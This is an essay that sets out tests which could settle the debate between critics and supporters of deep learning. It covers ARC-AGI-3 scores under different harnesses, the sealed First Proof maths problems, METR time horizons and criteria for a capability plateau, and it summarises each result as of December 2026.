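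High scores on the first two versions of ARC are now less informative. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, keep the ones whose solutions a program can check, train the model on its own successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that something like this has happened, accidentally or deliberately. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to ARC's colours by their correct code numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

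Solving the puzzles no longer requires a leading company's model, either. In December 2026, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's competition. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says her system reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

ARC Prize first reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest launch score on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.37%, and later put Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. Progress was slow for a few months. Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

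All these scores come from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. In this harness, the model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of losing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning.

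| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the sceptical conclusion that the software seems to matter more than the reasoning, because Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat its own best Standard score by 34 points. It also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

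OpenAI had already given the opposite interpretation in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. In OpenAI's view, the Standard harness is like making a person forget their train of thought after every move. Chollet partly agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but thought it fair to use general settings available to every customer.

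Chollet's distinction is the right one. Researchers working with Duke University had tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a custom harness, and it scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no knowledge of any game, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself. The gap does reveal a weakness, since Astra evidently chose its notes badly, but the weakness is in memory rather than in abstraction, where critics had predicted it. An odd result in the table supports this reading. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a model that cannot reason in private has to put its thinking into notes, which the harness keeps.

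Even the Standard scores are hard to reconcile with a ceiling. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness, up from 0.50% for the best model eight months earlier. ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten people, but the expectation was still wrong.

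A better objection is that Claude Opus 5 may have been trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. It was the first of these models whose developers knew the benchmark's format while building it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

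ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a model makes in the game. A model that has practised on a million similar games may need few moves in a new one, but by Chollet's definition it would have acquired the skill inefficiently because its total experience was so large. People also bring years of experience, including with video games, but they have played far fewer than a million.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Both sides should expect low scores at first, because the designers look for tasks that current models fail, so those scores won't distinguish the positions. The time models take to catch up is more informative. They took about five years on ARC-AGI-1, at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and six months on ARC-AGI-3 if the adapter counts. Critics should expect models to take much longer on ARC-AGI-4, while supporters should expect them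 to catch up quickly again.

### Sealed problems

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. They had already proved the answers but kept them encrypted for about a week, so a model could not have copied them from its training data. First Proof also has a fixed list of problems on which failures count, which OpenAI's 722 manuscripts lacked.

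The organisers tested public models, with one attempt at each question, and got two correct proofs. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system then solved six of the questions, in the majority opinion of the experts who checked its proofs. OpenAI at first thought that an internal model had also solved six, but withdrew one proof after learning of an error. People had given that model some help, including choosing among its attempts.

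Someone who thought networks could only recombine existing proofs might have given them a 10% chance of solving each question. If the questions were independent, five or more successes would then happen about once in 600 trials. The result is strong evidence against that view, though an older paper could still contain most of the argument for a sealed answer. After the discoveries of 2026, a new round would separate the positions only if the questions were harder, for example by requiring a new definition as well as a proof.

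### Old text and later discoveries

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text written before 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence for supporters, because the theory could not have been in the training data. Failure would be only weak evidence for critics, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also didn't come up with the theory. A supporter might put the probability of failure at 95% and a critic at 99.9%, so failure would favor the critic's position by a ratio of only 1.05.

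A fairer test would use several hundred modest discoveries from the decade after the cut-off. The model could propose explanations for results that puzzled scientists at the time, and judges could compare its success rate with theirs. Critics should expect it to repeat the theories in its training text, and supporters should expect it to find a fair number of the theories that came later.

Existing models are too small for this test. In December 2025 Daniel Göttlich and colleagues described Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights and cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Each model trains on about 80 billion tokens, which by the usual formula takes about 1/300 of the computing used to train Chinchilla in 2022. A larger model would need more old text than anyone has yet digitised well. The text must also contain no later material, since a modern preface or a wrongly dated scan could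 reveal the answer. No one has yet produced a convincing result in either direction.

### Removing the tools

If symbolic components do the reasoning, a model should do much worse without them, and later models should not close the gap. Supporters of deep learning expect the gap to shrink as networks improve. Experimenters can test this by giving each model the same problems with and without the ability to run code. Both conditions must allow the same amount of text and memory, because a difference in either could also affect the results.

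Claude Opus 5's scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the difficulty. The model scored 30.2% without running code, while Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly 100% for the same model in a harness that let it write and run programs. The harness also kept a searchable log of every position, so the gain may have come from memory as much as from code. The vendor also measured the higher score itself, and outsiders can presumably test only on the public games.

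Astra is a better case because it scored 99.9% without a code interpreter. It did invent a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for planned changes to two mechanisms. ARC Prize describes such notes as a compact symbolic model of the game. Marcus could reasonably cite this as evidence that reasoning needs symbols. It doesn't support his claim that engineers must build the symbols in, because a trained network invented, wrote and interpreted this notation. The 2025 olympiad results, achieved without proof checkers, support the same conclusion. Models with tools are still better at very long arithmetic, just as people are better at it with calculators.

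### Learning that lasts

An LLM normally loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends, because its weights have not changed, whereas a person who learns a card game on Monday still plays better on Friday. This test would measure what a network learns once people are using it, while BabyLM tests how much it learns from limited text before then.

Experimenters could let a model play a new game for an hour, clear the conversation, and give it a harder version of the game a week later. They would compare it with a copy that had never played, and repeat earlier tests to see whether learning the game had damaged other skills. They would also have to decide beforehand whether saved notes count as learning. Notes are enough for many practical purposes, but critics who say that networks learn inefficiently are talking about how networks update their weights.

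In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT trained a language model to write its own study material from a new passage and then update its weights on it. The model then answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that networks have had since the 1980s. So far the evidence favours the critics. However, developers have had less commercial reason to solve this problem than to improve reasoning, because notes and longer conversations serve many customers well enough.

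### Reliability

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. It fits a curve to successes and failures, which can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how sharply success falls with length. In 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies that k is about 1. If the same curve held further out, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds.

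Critics often say that such numbers overstate models' abilities, because few employers would accept a 50% failure rate. They are right about the practical value, but the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at about the same rate, doubling roughly every seven months. This does not refute LeCun's argument about compounding errors, because with a constant chance of a fatal error per minute, the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, and both grow as the error rate falls. The positions differ on whether the error rate will keep falling. Critics should expect the 80% and 99% horizons to level off while the 50% horizon grows, and supporters should expect all three to keep growing.

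METR's tasks are now too short to settle this. In February 2026 it estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours, and later lowered the estimate to about 12. In May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks are also software problems that a program can score, so the horizons may not apply to other work.

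Measuring high reliability requires many attempts more than long tasks. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure, so a tester needs roughly 300 successes in a row to claim with 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% reliable.

### What a plateau would look like

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If each measurement has a typical error of two points, the difference between two measurements has a typical error of 2√2, or about 2.8, so a score would have to fall about 5.5 points below that trend to be statistically convincing. A complete stop would produce that shortfall in about five months, and a halving of the growth rate would produce it in just over nine.

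Progress comes in jumps when companies release new models, which adds noise beyond measurement error. The best score barely moved in the year after GPT-4's release, and after 15 months it had gained only 3.8 points, compared with about ten on the trend of that period. Anyone who declared a plateau then would have been wrong, because the best score was back on the old trend by the end of the second year.

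A reasonable criterion for a plateau is that the best score rises at less than half its previous rate for at least two years. Starting from 174 in November 2026, the score would have to stay below 188 until November 2028. At the present rate, it would reach 188 in November 2027. A shorter minimum would have given a false alarm in 2024, though Marcus's supporters may find two years too long to wait.

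Three other conditions are necessary. The computing power used for training must keep growing, or the slowdown may reflect a shortage of money. Companies must not be withholding their best models, as OpenAI has done for safety reasons. The index must still contain tests that the best models often fail. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, a rise from 98% to 99% on a test changes the estimated capability about 18 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, so at high scores a few faulty questions could hide progress or falsely suggest it.

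A plateau that met all these conditions would be good evidence that current methods had stalled. It would not prove that deep learning could go no further, because a new training method could end the plateau, as reinforcement learning may have ended one in 2024.

### Expected outcomes

| Test | Critics should expect | Supporters should expect | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | Scores stay far below human level | Scores approach human level | Favours supporters; 81.2% on the Standard harness, 100% with the adapter, but models may have practised on similar games |
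| New ideas (ARC-AGI-4) | Low scores for years | A rapid rise after low initial scores | Not yet released |
| Sealed research problems (First Proof) | Few or no correct proofs | Correct proofs for many problems | Favours supporters; five or six of ten in the first round |
| Later discoveries from old text | Only theories already in the text | A fair number of later findings | No convincing result |
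| The same model without code tools | A large, lasting drop | A drop that shrinks with newer models | Favours supporters on games and olympiad problems; few comparisons hold memory equal |
| Lasting learning from a few examples | Little learning, or loss of old skills | Learning that lasts without such loss | Favours critics so far |
| Reliability on long tasks | 80% and 99% horizons level off | All horizons keep growing | 50% and 80% horizons grew together until the tasks became too short |
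| Two years on a capability index | Less than half the previous rate | At least half the previous rate | No plateau; the next full test ends in November 2028 |
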